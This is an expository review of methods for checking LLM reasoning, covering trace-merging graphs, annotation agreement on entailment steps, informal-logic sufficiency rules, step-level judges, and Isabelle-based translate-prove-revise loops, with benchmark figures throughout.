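Current models usually reason at length in prose before answering, and their reasoning can differ each time they attempt a question. Parulekar and colleagues combine these attempts into a single graph. Four models each answer a question three times, producing 12 reasoning traces. Another model converts each trace into a graph of steps and premises. Their program then merges steps that mean the same thing and counts how many traces contain each step.

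A fact's weight is the share of traces that state it. The weight of any later step is

weight = share of traces that state the step × average weight of its premises

If traces reach the same step from different premises, the program uses the set of premises with the highest average weight. Suppose all 12 traces state one fact and nine state another, giving the facts weights of 1 and 0.75. If eight traces draw a conclusion from these facts, its weight is 8/12 × 0.875, or about 0.58. The program chooses the answer with the greatest weight.

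This method is less strict than those of NLProofS and NELLIE, which score a tree by its weakest part. If all 12 traces state one premise and only one trace states the other, the average is still 0.54. A premise that one model made up can therefore remain in a well-supported argument.

On one question about American tax law, the traces split six to six on whether a statement about a tax bill followed from the law. Both groups began with the same facts, but the wrong answer depended on a miscalculation that appeared in only two traces. The steps behind the right answer had more support, so the program chose it. A reader of the graph could also find the error by checking that calculation.

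Across seven sets of questions in law, science, medicine, stories and logic, the method answered 69.4% correctly. A simple vote among the 12 answers scored 69.0%, and two methods in which models discuss their answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%. The graph therefore does little to improve accuracy, and it required the models to generate about four times as much text as the vote did. The clearest gain was on tied votes, about 5% of cases, where the graph picked the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 41% for a random choice.

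The method did worst on logic problems whose correct answer was "uncertain". On these problems, it corrected one of the vote's wrong answers but replaced nine of its right answers with wrong ones. There are many ways to show that something remains uncertain, so traces with the right answer had few steps in common.

The graphs were more useful to readers. Eighteen students looked for the main reason behind the majority's answer and the point where the two sides diverged. They were right about as often with the graphs (82%) as with the 12 original traces and a vote count (82%) or a transcript of models debating (79%). But they were faster with the graphs, taking a median of 3.4 minutes per question, compared with 5.1 for the traces and 4.4 for the transcript, and 14 of the 18 preferred the graphs.

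A step's weight measures agreement, not validity, so a misconception shared by several models gains weight just as a correct step does. The graph also depends on the model that extracts it. When Parulekar and colleagues used a smaller model for extraction, accuracy fell to 68.3%, slightly below the simple vote.

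## Judging whether a step holds

Errors add up over the steps of a tree, as they do over the links of a chain. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right, a three-step tree is entirely right 73% of the time and a ten-step tree only 35%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula for *N* steps that each fail with probability *ε*:

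P(every step is right) = (1 − *ε*)ᴺ

The formula can come close even though real errors aren't independent. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) reports how often language models followed ten linked rules when assessing medical trials for bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rules 98.9% of the time, so the formula predicts that it would follow all ten in 89.4% of trials, and the actual figure was 89.0%. For Qwen3 32B, which followed the rules 80.8% of the time, the prediction was 11.9% and the actual figure was 8.8%.

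Errors also tend to cluster. In the reasoning traces studied in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after an incorrect one. Clustering makes an entirely correct chain slightly more likely than if the same number of errors were spread evenly, because the errors fall in fewer chains. But a checker that misses one bad step often misses several.

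### Why annotators disagree

Every step in EntailmentBank is supposed to be valid, so a classifier trained only on it gets no invalid examples. To collect some, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, had a model generate explanations for wrong answers to exam questions. One explanation was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowd workers then labelled 3,673 of these one-step explanations. Three workers judged each one, and three more did so if there was no majority.

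The workers marked whether each fact was generally true. They then assumed that all the facts were true and decided whether the conclusion would follow. For example, if dogs are animals and animals can fly, it follows that dogs can fly. The possible answers were "yes", "no", "it depends" and "unsure". The instructions explain how to treat false facts, but not how large a gap in the reasoning is acceptable.

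The same researchers later collected labels for steps written by GPT-3. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* compares agreement on both sets of labels with agreement on its own dataset, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), whose labeling instructions are much more detailed.

| Dataset | Annotators | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
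|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer | Crowd workers | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3 steps | Crowd workers | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| RDTE | Four of the paper's authors | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Raw agreement is the proportion of judgments that match. It can look high even if people are guessing, because two annotators who both usually answer "yes" will often match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

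As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Entailer's alpha of 0.34 means that its annotators disagreed about two thirds as often as they would have by chance. For RDTE's annotators, the fraction was just under half. Some of this improvement probably comes from the annotators rather than the instructions, since RDTE's annotators had written the rules together. Crowd workers using the same rules might agree less.

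Trained annotators also disagree about whether a step holds. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, ran three pilot rounds to select and train annotators, then had five people judge every step of language models' answers. Agreement (alpha) was 0.46 for steps that draw an inference. In 18% of the answers, at least one step was too disputed to label. Among 52 disputed inferences, the most common difficulties were calculations or units (42%), unclear references (31%) and an invalid inference in an earlier step (29%).

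The last of these depends on a convention. Suppose a solution contains the wrong equation 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 and then correctly derives *x* = 5 from it. Under Entailer's instructions, the second step is valid. Under the annotation guidelines of *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult maths problems, it is incorrect because it relies on an error. Jacovi and colleagues leave its correctness undefined. A checker's accuracy on one of these datasets therefore can't be compared directly with its accuracy on another.

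### Separating true facts from good reasoning

Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023), in *BaRDa*, combined 3,000 steps from EntailmentBank, Entailer and GPT-3 into a dataset that labels truth and validity separately. One of its valid steps starts from a false premise:

- A magnet can pick up wooden objects.
- A pencil is made of wood.
- Therefore, a magnet can pick up pencils.

The two labels give four kinds of step. The table shows an example of each and the percentage of them that GPT-4 judged correctly. A step counts as "all true" only if its conclusion is true as well.

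| Statements | Step | Example | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Valid | Armour is made of metal. Metal conducts electricity. So armour conducts electricity. | 92.1 |
| All true | Invalid | Armour is made of metal. Metal conducts heat. So armour conducts electricity. | 42.1 |
| Some false | Valid | Armour is made of wood. Wood conducts electricity. So armour conducts electricity. | 75.2 |
| Some false | Invalid | Armour is made of metal. Metal conducts electricity. So armour conducts water. | 90.0 |

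GPT-4 accepted more than half of the invalid steps whose statements were all true. It did much better when truth and validity matched, as one would expect if it partly judges a step by whether its sentences sound true. This is a serious weakness for entailment trees, because when the facts come from a trusted corpus and the answer is correct, a bad step will usually be made of true statements, the kind GPT-4 judged worst.

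These results are from 2023, and current models are far stronger, but *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes the same confusion in later models. BaRDa is also easier than real use in one respect, because Clark and colleagues kept the crowd-labelled steps on which annotators agreed most. Even so, they mention steps that sensible people would dispute, such as the step from the premises that plutonium is radioactive and not fissile to the conclusion that it is dangerous.

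### Rules from informal logic

RDTE takes its standard from informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language. According to *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), the field developed because formal methods were a poor fit for everyday arguments. It replaced the requirement of true premises and a valid inference with three criteria, which *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines roughly as follows:

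- **Acceptability:** it is rational to believe the premise.
- **Relevance:** the premise contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion.
- **Sufficiency:** the premises together give enough support to make the conclusion rational.

Sufficiency is the hardest criterion to meet. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that irrelevant premises can't provide enough support, and that even acceptable and relevant ones may not.

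RDTE's annotators scored each premise from 1 to 5 for acceptability, relevance and redundancy, with 5 always the best score. A premise is irrelevant if it adds no support even on its own, and redundant if it adds nothing to the other premises. If two premises paraphrase each other, both can be relevant, but one is redundant. For science questions, acceptability meant factual accuracy. The annotators didn't score acceptability for HotpotQA questions, because few people know facts like an actor's year of birth.

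They then scored the sufficiency of the whole set from 1 to 5, and a set passed with a 4 or 5. More than 30 rules limited this score, including:

- A premise that merely restates the hypothesis limits the score to 2.
- Any logical error limits it to 2.
- Any two of the following limit it to 2: a redundant premise, an untrue premise, an irrelevant premise or missing information.
- A gap that a ten-year-old couldn't fill limits it to 3.
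- A gap that a ten-year-old could fill limits it to 4.

In one published example, the question is which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The options are folding, erosion, deposition and sedimentation, and the hypothesis is "Erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide." A language model generated three premises.

| Premise | Acceptability | Relevance | Redundancy |
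|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The Grand Canyon is a landscape. | 5 | 3 | 5 |

All three premises are true, and the hypothesis is the right answer, but the set scored only 2 for sufficiency. The premises state that the canyon widened and that erosion *can* change landscapes, but not that erosion widened this canyon. Folding can change a landscape too, so replacing "erosion" with "folding" would give an equally good argument for a wrong answer. The third premise also contributed to the low score because it hardly affects the argument. Under another rule, annotators ignore the word "best" if the premises don't discuss the other options, so that word didn't lower the score.

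Even this carefully annotated example is slightly inconsistent. The written justification calls the third premise redundant, but the table marks it down for relevance.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote all of the roughly 1,000 sets of premises in RDTE, and only 27% passed. About half (49%) had at least one irrelevant premise, and 36% had a redundant one. The sample deliberately included hypotheses based on wrong answers, so the 27% doesn't measure how often the models can explain correct ones. No set passed for a wrong science answer, but some did for wrong HotpotQA answers, where a valid step from false premises could still score well.

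For science questions, the sufficiency score therefore combines the two properties that BaRDa separates. A set of premises can fail because one is false, even if the conclusion would follow from them, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is bad.

### Models as judges of steps

*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* compares several models on whether they accept the same sets as the annotators. The measure is F0.5, which combines precision (the share of accepted sets that are good) with recall (the share of good sets accepted):

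F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

This gives more weight to precision, because a search that rejects a good set can often find another, while accepting a bad set wastes time on its premises and may produce a bad tree. The figures below are percentages.

| Judge | Precision, science | Recall, science | F0.5, science | F0.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE's filter | 33 | 76 | 37 | 36 |
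| Classifier trained on many inference datasets | 42 | 68 | 45 | 44 |
| Entailer's model | 45 | 68 | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4 with BaRDa's instructions | 40 | 72 | 44 | 48 |
| GPT-4 with RDTE's rules and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| Small classifier trained on GPT-4's labels | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

If 27% of the sets are good, accepting every set would score about 32, so NELLIE's filter was only slightly better than no filter. The instructions raised GPT-4's score on science questions by 15 points.

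GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to call hundreds of times per question, so the RDTE paper used it to label about 24,000 sets of premises in each domain and trained small classifiers on those labels. The best classifier scored higher than GPT-4 but was stricter, rejecting 43% of the good science sets. All these models are now old, but training a small, cheap model on a larger one's labels is still a practical way to check many steps.

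The next table compares TREEWISE's results when it uses ordinary filters and when it uses filters trained on GPT-4's labels. The tree score is GPT-4's rating of a tree's weakest step.

| Questions and source | Correct answers, ordinary filters | Correct answers, trained filters | Tree score, ordinary filters | Tree score, trained filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, WorldTree facts | 72.8 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 75.2 |
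| EntailmentBank, Wikipedia | 69.0 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 66.6 |

The accuracy gains are stronger evidence than the tree scores. GPT-4 assigned the tree scores using the same rules it had used to label the training data, so the trained filters may partly have learned GPT-4's biases. The first accuracy gain amounts to about 22 more correct answers on the 340 EntailmentBank questions.

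### Checking long chains

In a long chain, a checker also has to decide what to do with steps that depend on doubtful ones. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, developed a method called ARES that judges each step only from claims it has already accepted. If the supplied facts are certain, it works like this:

```
repeat many times:
    accepted = the supplied facts
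    for each step, in order:
        p = probability that the accepted claims entail its conclusion
        add the conclusion to accepted with probability p
score of each step = average of its p over all the repeats
```

Suppose the first conclusion has a probability of 0.8. The second has a probability of 0.9 if the first is accepted and 0.1 otherwise. The second step's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A valid step that relies on a bad earlier step therefore gets a low score.

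With ARES, 265 repeats are enough to be 90% sure that every score in a ten-step chain is within 0.1 of its exact value. This statistical guarantee covers only the error from random sampling, so more repeats won't correct the model's mistakes in estimating a step's probability.

On very long artificial chains, ARES detected errors with an F1 score of 90.3%, 27.6 points above the next best method. Its advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On the PRMBench benchmark, asking a language model to judge the whole chain worked equally well with GPT-4o mini and slightly better with Qwen3-4B.

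*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that checking each step can be worse than judging the whole answer. It compares models trained to pick the best of many answers in 14 subjects, including law and medicine. Some scored every step, and others gave one score to the whole answer. Scoring steps worked better in maths, where people had labelled the training steps. Across the 14 subjects, where another language model had labelled the steps, the most reliable method was to write an assessment of the whole answer and then give a verdict.

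Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Labels from a language model contain mistakes, and a checker that stops at the first error will reject a long answer that later corrects itself. The first problem applies fully to entailment trees, given how much even human annotators disagree about whether a step holds. The second hardly applies, because the steps in a tree lead to the hypothesis and none withdraws an earlier one.

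Earlier results favoured checking each step separately. Jacovi and colleagues had language models judge whether reasoning chains were correct, either with one question about the whole chain or by judging each step and combining the results. Judging each step raised PaLM 2's score from 61.9 to 76.4 (the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect chains). This result and that of the 14-subject test can both be right, because this test measured whether the reasoning was correct and the 14-subject test measured whether the chosen answer was.

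A checker's accuracy also depends on the kind of inference. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) reports that a Gemini model checking medical reasoning was right 98% of the time about claims of cause and effect, but only 49% of the time on problems that required combining several clinical details. The paper counts reasoning as valid whenever it leads to the right label, so a checker that caught bad reasoning behind a correct label would be marked wrong.

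### How strict a step should be

If every leaf in a tree is true and every step follows by strict deduction, the hypothesis must be true, however many steps there are. The everyday standard doesn't guarantee this. For example, most people would accept that birds can fly, that a penguin is a bird, and that if both are true, penguins can fly. Entailer's annotation form had an option for cases like this, where the facts are generally correct but "don't hold for this particular situation".

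But a strict test also rejects many steps that most people would accept. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* describes a strict check of 1,305 steps from human-written proofs, in which a program tested whether each conclusion followed from the premises the writer had cited. In 230 steps it didn't, but in 191 of those the conclusion did follow from the full set of premises, and the writer had failed to cite some that were needed. For example, one writer concluded that a German politician had belonged to two parliaments but cited only the premise about the parliaments, not the one stating that he was a German politician.

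Of the other 39 failures, 18 came from errors in the formal translation or the dataset. The remaining 21, fewer than 2% of the steps checked, were real mistakes by the writers, such as inferring "neither A nor B" from "not both A and B". Most of the failures under the strict test therefore don't show poor reasoning, but the 191 missing citations are still faults if a tree is meant to list everything its conclusion depends on.

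RDTE's standard is looser than deduction in one way and stricter in another. It allows gaps that a ten-year-old could fill, but it penalises irrelevant premises and premises that restate the hypothesis, neither of which makes a deduction invalid. These penalties help to exclude trivial explanations.

The choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of model. With BaRDa's instructions, GPT-4 accepted 85% of the steps labeled valid in BaRDa. With RDTE's rules and examples, it accepted 46% of them, or 58% if a score of 4 counted as acceptance. None of these figures is the correct one, because a step can also fail under RDTE's rules for faults that BaRDa's annotators did not have to consider.

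For everyday subjects, a reasonable compromise is to require that the conclusion follow strictly from the premises, but judge the premises themselves by a looser standard. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that writes out the unstated premises a step would need to follow strictly, then uses a language model to judge whether each is acceptable. The penguin argument would need the premise that *all* birds can fly, which a reader can see is false. Without checking the premises, the system could justify a step with any premise that makes it follow, even a false one such as "the sky is purple".

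## Checking explanations with a theorem prover

A theorem prover can show that a hypothesis strictly follows from a set of facts, but only after the sentences are translated into logic. LangPro, which builds tableaux, stays close to the original wording. Most later work uses general-purpose provers, which need a full translation into formulas. A mistake in the translation can make a good explanation fail the check or a bad one pass.

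### An audit by hand

Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, tested whether human-written explanations are logically valid. They sampled 100 explanations each from e-SNLI, WorldTree and QASC, where every explanation has two facts. Researchers translated each premise, explanation and hypothesis into formulas by hand, then put the explanation in one of five categories. The figures are percentages.

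| Category | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with every fact needed | 31 | 18 | 12 |
| Valid, with unnecessary facts | 31 | 8 | 27 |
| Missing a plausible premise | 18 | 22 | 39 |
| Logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all" | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| No discernible argument | 10 | 35 | 16 |
| **Total valid** | **63** | **25** | **39** |

These percentages all match whole-number counts out of 49 or 51, which suggests that the counts cover only about half of each sample. If so, the totals could be off by 12 to 14 points either way. The two annotators chose the same category for only 72% of the explanations they both examined.

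Many of the failures are hard to notice without formulas. One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is an exception to the rule that environmental changes affect a plant's traits, and the answer is seed type. The explanation includes the facts that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.

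The answer doesn't strictly follow, because the environment might affect inherited characteristics too. Valentino and colleagues charitably read the last fact as "affects *only* its acquired characteristics". Even then, the proof needs the premise that if a change in the environment affects a trait, the environment affects that trait, so they classified the explanation as "missing a plausible premise". Under RDTE's informal standard, a gap this small would probably be acceptable.

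Other failures were more serious. One QASC explanation supports the answer that chordates are vertebrates by stating that both have a closed circulatory system. That doesn't support the answer, because earthworms also have a closed circulatory system and aren't vertebrates. The answer is also backwards, since vertebrates are a kind of chordate.

Some of the valid explanations weren't much use either. Half of the valid ones in e-SNLI contained something unnecessary, often because the worker had just repeated the hypothesis. For the hypothesis that people are bandaging an injured head, one worker wrote that people are bandaging an injured head wound.

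### A loop of translation, proof and revision

Translating explanations by hand is slow and takes trained experts. In 2024, Quan and colleagues automated this in a system called Explanation-Refiner. A year later, they added several checks in its successor, Faithful-Refiner. In both systems, a language model translates the sentences, and Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, tests the result. If Isabelle/HOL finds no proof, the language model revises the explanation and the system tries again.

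The formulas describe events. For example, "A woman is playing a violin" becomes

∃*x y e*. Woman(*x*) ∧ Violin(*y*) ∧ Playing(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, *x*) ∧ Patient(*e*, *y*)

In words, there is a woman *x*, a violin *y* and an event of playing *e*, in which the woman does the playing and the violin is what she plays. The fact "A violin is an instrument" becomes

∀*x*. Violin(*x*) → Instrument(*x*)

or "for every *x*, if *x* is a violin, then *x* is an instrument". Together they entail that a woman is playing an instrument. The premise in the dataset also mentions that she is smiling and that the background is turquoise. In this notation, each detail is a separate condition, so a proof can simply ignore the ones it doesn't need.

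Faithful-Refiner's loop works roughly like this:

```
repeat up to ten times:
    parse each sentence into its subject, verb and object
    translate the sentences into formulas
    check words such as "all" and "some" against general knowledge
    fix syntax errors (up to five attempts)
    try to prove "False", and fix the facts if this succeeds
    search for a proof of the hypothesis
    if there is one, keep only the facts it uses and stop
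    write a sketch of the proof and test each step
    revise the explanation, using the step that failed
```

Trying to prove "False" tests whether the formulas for the facts contradict each other. In standard logic, contradictory statements entail everything, so if the prover can derive "False", it can also derive any hypothesis, and a proof of the hypothesis is worthless.

To write the sketch, the language model first picks out the "if … then" relations in the explanation, and a small algebra program combines them. For example, if rain makes the grass wet, and wet grass keeps children from playing outside, then rain keeps them from playing outside. The sketch divides the proof into steps so that the system can find the step that fails.

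Isabelle and the provers it calls guarantee only that the formulas entail the hypothesis. The language model does the parsing, the translation, the check on "all" and "some", and the revision, and can make mistakes at any of these steps.

### The park-bench pair in the loop

The park-bench pair from e-SNLI shows the effect of leaving a fact out of an explanation. Its explanation is one sentence, "A man and woman are at the park". The formulas below are slightly simplified.

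| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Premise | Man(*x*) ∧ Woman(*y*) ∧ ParkBench(*z*) ∧ Sit(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, *x*) ∧ Agent(*e*, *y*) ∧ … |
| Explanation | ∃*x y z*. Man(*x*) ∧ Woman(*y*) ∧ Park(*z*) ∧ At(*x*, *z*) ∧ At(*y*, *z*) |
| Hypothesis | ∃*x*. People(*x*) ∧ Outside(*x*) |

The sketch begins by taking Man(*x*) ∧ Woman(*y*) from the premise, which the prover confirms at once. The next step is People(*x*) ∧ Outside(*x*), with a comment that the man and woman are outside because they are at the park. The proof fails at this step because the prover treats these predicates as arbitrary names, and no formula connects "Man" to "People" or "Park" to "Outside".

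The system returns the failed step to the language model, which revises the explanation. A suitable revision would add that men and women are people, and that anyone at a park is outside. The language model relied on these facts when it wrote the comment but left them out of the explanation.

Quan and colleagues (2025) show the full repair of an explanation for a QASC hypothesis, "Some viruses have a coating of phospholipids." The original explanation had two facts: some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins, and proteins are sometimes coats of a virus. The prover could not derive the hypothesis because neither fact linked "envelope" to "coating". The revision added that an envelope can be considered a type of coating, and the next proof attempt succeeded. It also added that phospholipids are a component of some viruses' envelopes, which repeats part of the first fact.

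### How many explanations the loop can repair

Quan and colleagues (2025) tested both systems on 100 examples from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of explanations with a proof when DeepSeek-V3 was the language model.

| Dataset | Explanation-Refiner, at first | Explanation-Refiner, after revision | Faithful-Refiner, at first | Faithful-Refiner, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 25 | 69 | 41 | 95 |
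| QASC | 4 | 38 | 17 | 90 |
| WorldTree | 3 | 31 | 7 | 73 |

DeepSeek-V3 was the best of the four models tested. The other three reached between 47% and 56% on WorldTree, which has the longest explanations. Faithful-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3 took an average of 1.5 rounds for a successful revision on e-SNLI and 3.6 on WorldTree.

The failed step was very useful feedback. When GPT-4o was told only that the proof had failed, and not where, its final rate on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%.

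The final percentages are for the revised explanations. Only the first attempts test the explanations that people wrote, and those rates are much lower.

### Gaps in the explanation or in the translation

A failed proof can mean that the explanation has a gap, that the translation is wrong, or that the prover missed a proof that exists. The 2021 audit helps distinguish gaps in the explanation from the other two causes. Quan and colleagues chose their samples by the same method as Valentino and colleagues, so the results should be roughly comparable.

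| Dataset | Valid by hand, 2021 (%) | Proof at first attempt, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 63 | 41 |
| QASC | 25 | 17 |
| WorldTree | 39 | 7 |

If every explanation that Faithful-Refiner proved on its first attempt was valid, it failed to prove about a third of the valid explanations in e-SNLI and QASC, and more than four fifths of those in WorldTree. Gaps in the explanations would then account for roughly two thirds of the first-attempt failures on e-SNLI and WorldTree, and about 90% on QASC. The rest would come from the translation or the proof search. These estimates are rough because the samples were small and an incorrect translation can also make an invalid explanation provable.

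The large difference for WorldTree isn't surprising. With about six facts per explanation, there are more chances for a translation error.

Comparisons between language models also suggest that the translation causes some of the failures. Explanation-Refiner's first-attempt rate on e-SNLI was 13% with GPT-4o mini and 31% with GPT-4o. Both models started from the same human-written explanations, so the difference must come from how they translated the sentences or wrote the proofs. In the 2024 study, Quan and colleagues attribute many low first-attempt rates to syntax errors, which stopped the prover from starting.

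In another experiment, GPT-4 did all the translation, while another model still revised the explanations and planned the proofs. Llama 2's success rate on e-SNLI rose from 7% to 65%, so it could evidently repair most explanations once GPT-4 had translated them. GPT-3.5's rates rose by only four or five points on QASC and WorldTree.

### Translations that preserve entailment

Reasonable translations of individual sentences can still fail as a set if the formulas use different names for the same thing. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, studied this problem by translating every sentence separately and measuring how often a prover could derive the hypothesis from the translated premises when the original premises entailed it.

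When GPT-4o translated the sentences into logic, the prover succeeded on only 2.9% of single steps from EntailmentBank and 1.5% of e-SNLI examples. With older programs, which parse a sentence's grammar and convert it to logic by rule, the rate was between 0 and 2.5%. In Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o's first-attempt rate on e-SNLI was 39%. The two studies used different examples and prompts, but much of the difference probably comes from Faithful-Refiner's translating the sentences together and fixing syntax errors.

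Some checks fail because the translator chooses names arbitrarily. In one example, a premise about volcanic eruptions uses "ashCloud" while another premise uses "ash". Elsewhere, "block" takes one argument in one formula (something blocks) and two in another (something blocks something else). A reader would connect these forms, but the prover treats them as unrelated.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to avoid such mismatches. The model wrote several translations of every sentence, and a program counted the successful combinations that included each translation. Training then made the model more likely to produce the translations with higher counts. The table gives success rates as percentages. In the "any of 16" rows, the translator wrote 16 versions of each sentence, and an example counted as a success if any combination gave a proof.

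| Translator | EntailmentBank | eQASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Small model, before this training | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Small model, after this training | 7.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o, any of 16 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Small model after training, any of 16 | 32.8 | 33.1 | 36.1 |

The small model learned to use fewer names and use them more consistently, but the best single translations still preserved fewer than one entailment in ten. The higher rates for 16 versions are generous, because two premises and a hypothesis with 16 versions each have 4,096 possible combinations.

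This training also rewards a translation for helping to complete a proof, even if it changes the sentence's meaning. Treating "ash" and "ash cloud" as the same thing is harmless here, but merging similar terms could erase a distinction that matters elsewhere. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets lack sentence pairs with small but crucial differences, which would reveal this kind of mistake.

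### Proofs from overgeneral facts

A prover can't detect a formula that has correct syntax but the wrong meaning. Errors with "all" and "some" are a common example. Overgeneral statements such as "Every bench is outdoors" can even make a proof easier to find.

Quan and colleagues (2025) tested Faithful-Refiner without its check on "all" and "some". They also searched 100 sets of formulas per model by hand for errors with these words. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3 as percentages.

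| Dataset | Proofs, with check | Proofs, without check | Errors, with check | Errors, without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 95 | 96 | 10 | 16 |
| QASC | 90 | 93 | 25 | 35 |
| WorldTree | 73 | 70 | 31 | 38 |

The proof rates barely changed, but errors became more common. Quan and colleagues attribute the increases to removing the check, although the published table labels the "with check" error figures with the older system's name. Either way, a system can have a high proof rate while many of its formulas misstate the facts.

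They also tried to measure fidelity automatically. A program converted each formula back into a simple sentence and scored its similarity to the original, with 1 for identical meaning. Faithful-Refiner averaged 0.79 on e-SNLI, 0.78 on QASC and 0.60 on WorldTree, compared with 0.67, 0.57 and 0.42 for Explanation-Refiner.

This measure is useful for comparing systems but misses important errors. For "The boy is inside of the building", a correct formula scored 0.93, and one that left out the building scored 0.81, which is higher than the average for any of the three datasets.

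### Proofs that don't use the premise

The park-bench formulas contain another error that the prover wouldn't catch. The explanation is about the man and woman in the premise, but its formula is true whenever some man and some woman are at a park, even if they aren't the people on the bench.

If the revision adds the two missing facts, that men and women are people and that anyone at a park is outside, the prover can derive from the explanation alone that somebody is outside. The proof would succeed even if the premise described two people indoors.

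Lee and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any proof that leaves out a premise. They also reject any hypothesis whose formula contains a name that appears in none of the premises. These rules exclude proofs that succeed only because of a hidden contradiction, and they would exclude the submarine proof too. But they don't check whether the premises a proof uses have kept their meaning.

### The rule that proves everything

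Even when the translation is perfect, a provable explanation can be trivial. Any explanation becomes provable if it includes a rule of the form "If [premise], then [hypothesis]", such as "If a man and a woman sit on a park bench, people are outside."

This rule would pass every check in the loop because it has correct syntax, contradicts nothing, uses the premise and agrees with general knowledge. The loop keeps only the facts that appear in the proof, so it could even discard the informative facts about parks and people.

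Human annotators sometimes write such rules. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This identifies the leaning, and not the vest, as the relevant detail, but gives no reason why leaning over a truck means touching it.

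It matters how often the loop produces rules like this. In their 2024 study, Quan and colleagues had people check whether the explanations revised by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 merely repeated or paraphrased the premise and hypothesis. None of the e-SNLI explanations did, and fairly few did in the other datasets, with the most in WorldTree. One would expect trivial rules there, since explanations with many facts are the hardest to repair properly.

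The same people checked whether the revised facts were true. All the revised facts for e-SNLI and WorldTree were consistent with common knowledge, but about 2% of the QASC explanations contained a false statement. Most of the errors were overgeneralisations, such as the statement that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false because snakes are tetrapods and have none.

These results suggest that trivial rules were uncommon in practice, at least for those two models. People had to establish this, because the proof rate would have been the same if trivial rules were common. One sign of a better rule is that it applies to other cases, but a proof doesn't measure this. "Anyone at a park is outside" could help explain thousands of caption pairs, while a rule about a man and a woman on a park bench explains very few.

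### When the prover accepts an unfaithful translation

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, measured separately whether the prover accepted a translation and whether the translation was faithful to the source. DeepSeek-V4-Flash translated 100 e-SNLI examples into Isabelle/HOL and could revise each translation up to five times. Another language model checked, for example, whether each formula meant the same as its sentence and whether any claim was missing.

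This loop may change the translation but not the explanation. If the explanation has a gap, a faithful translation must keep it, so a formula that fills the gap counts as an error. Explanation-Refiner and Faithful-Refiner, by contrast, revise explanations to fill such gaps.

Isabelle reported no errors in 99.7% of the final translations, but only 63.3% were also judged faithful. Because the 99.7% counts translations without errors, it isn't directly comparable with Faithful-Refiner's proof rates. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial reasoning problems, both figures were close to 100%. Ordinary captions and explanations are evidently much harder to translate than sentences generated by a program.

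The 63.3% is uncertain because a language model judged the fidelity. On e-SNLI, its judgments matched those of human annotators only 70.2% of the time. It marked 16.4% of the faithful translations as unfaithful and 39.2% of the unfaithful ones as faithful. If those error rates held for all the examples, the true share of faithful translations would be about 54%. This correction is rough because the human sample was small, but it would make the gap between acceptance and fidelity wider than reported.

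Revision can also damage a good translation. Annotators examined 25 of the e-SNLI examples before and after revision and found that the loop had corrected four translations and broken two. In both broken translations, the model had added something to the premises that wasn't in the source. One addition stated that someone is human. The checker may have missed it because it is a natural assumption about a person in a caption.

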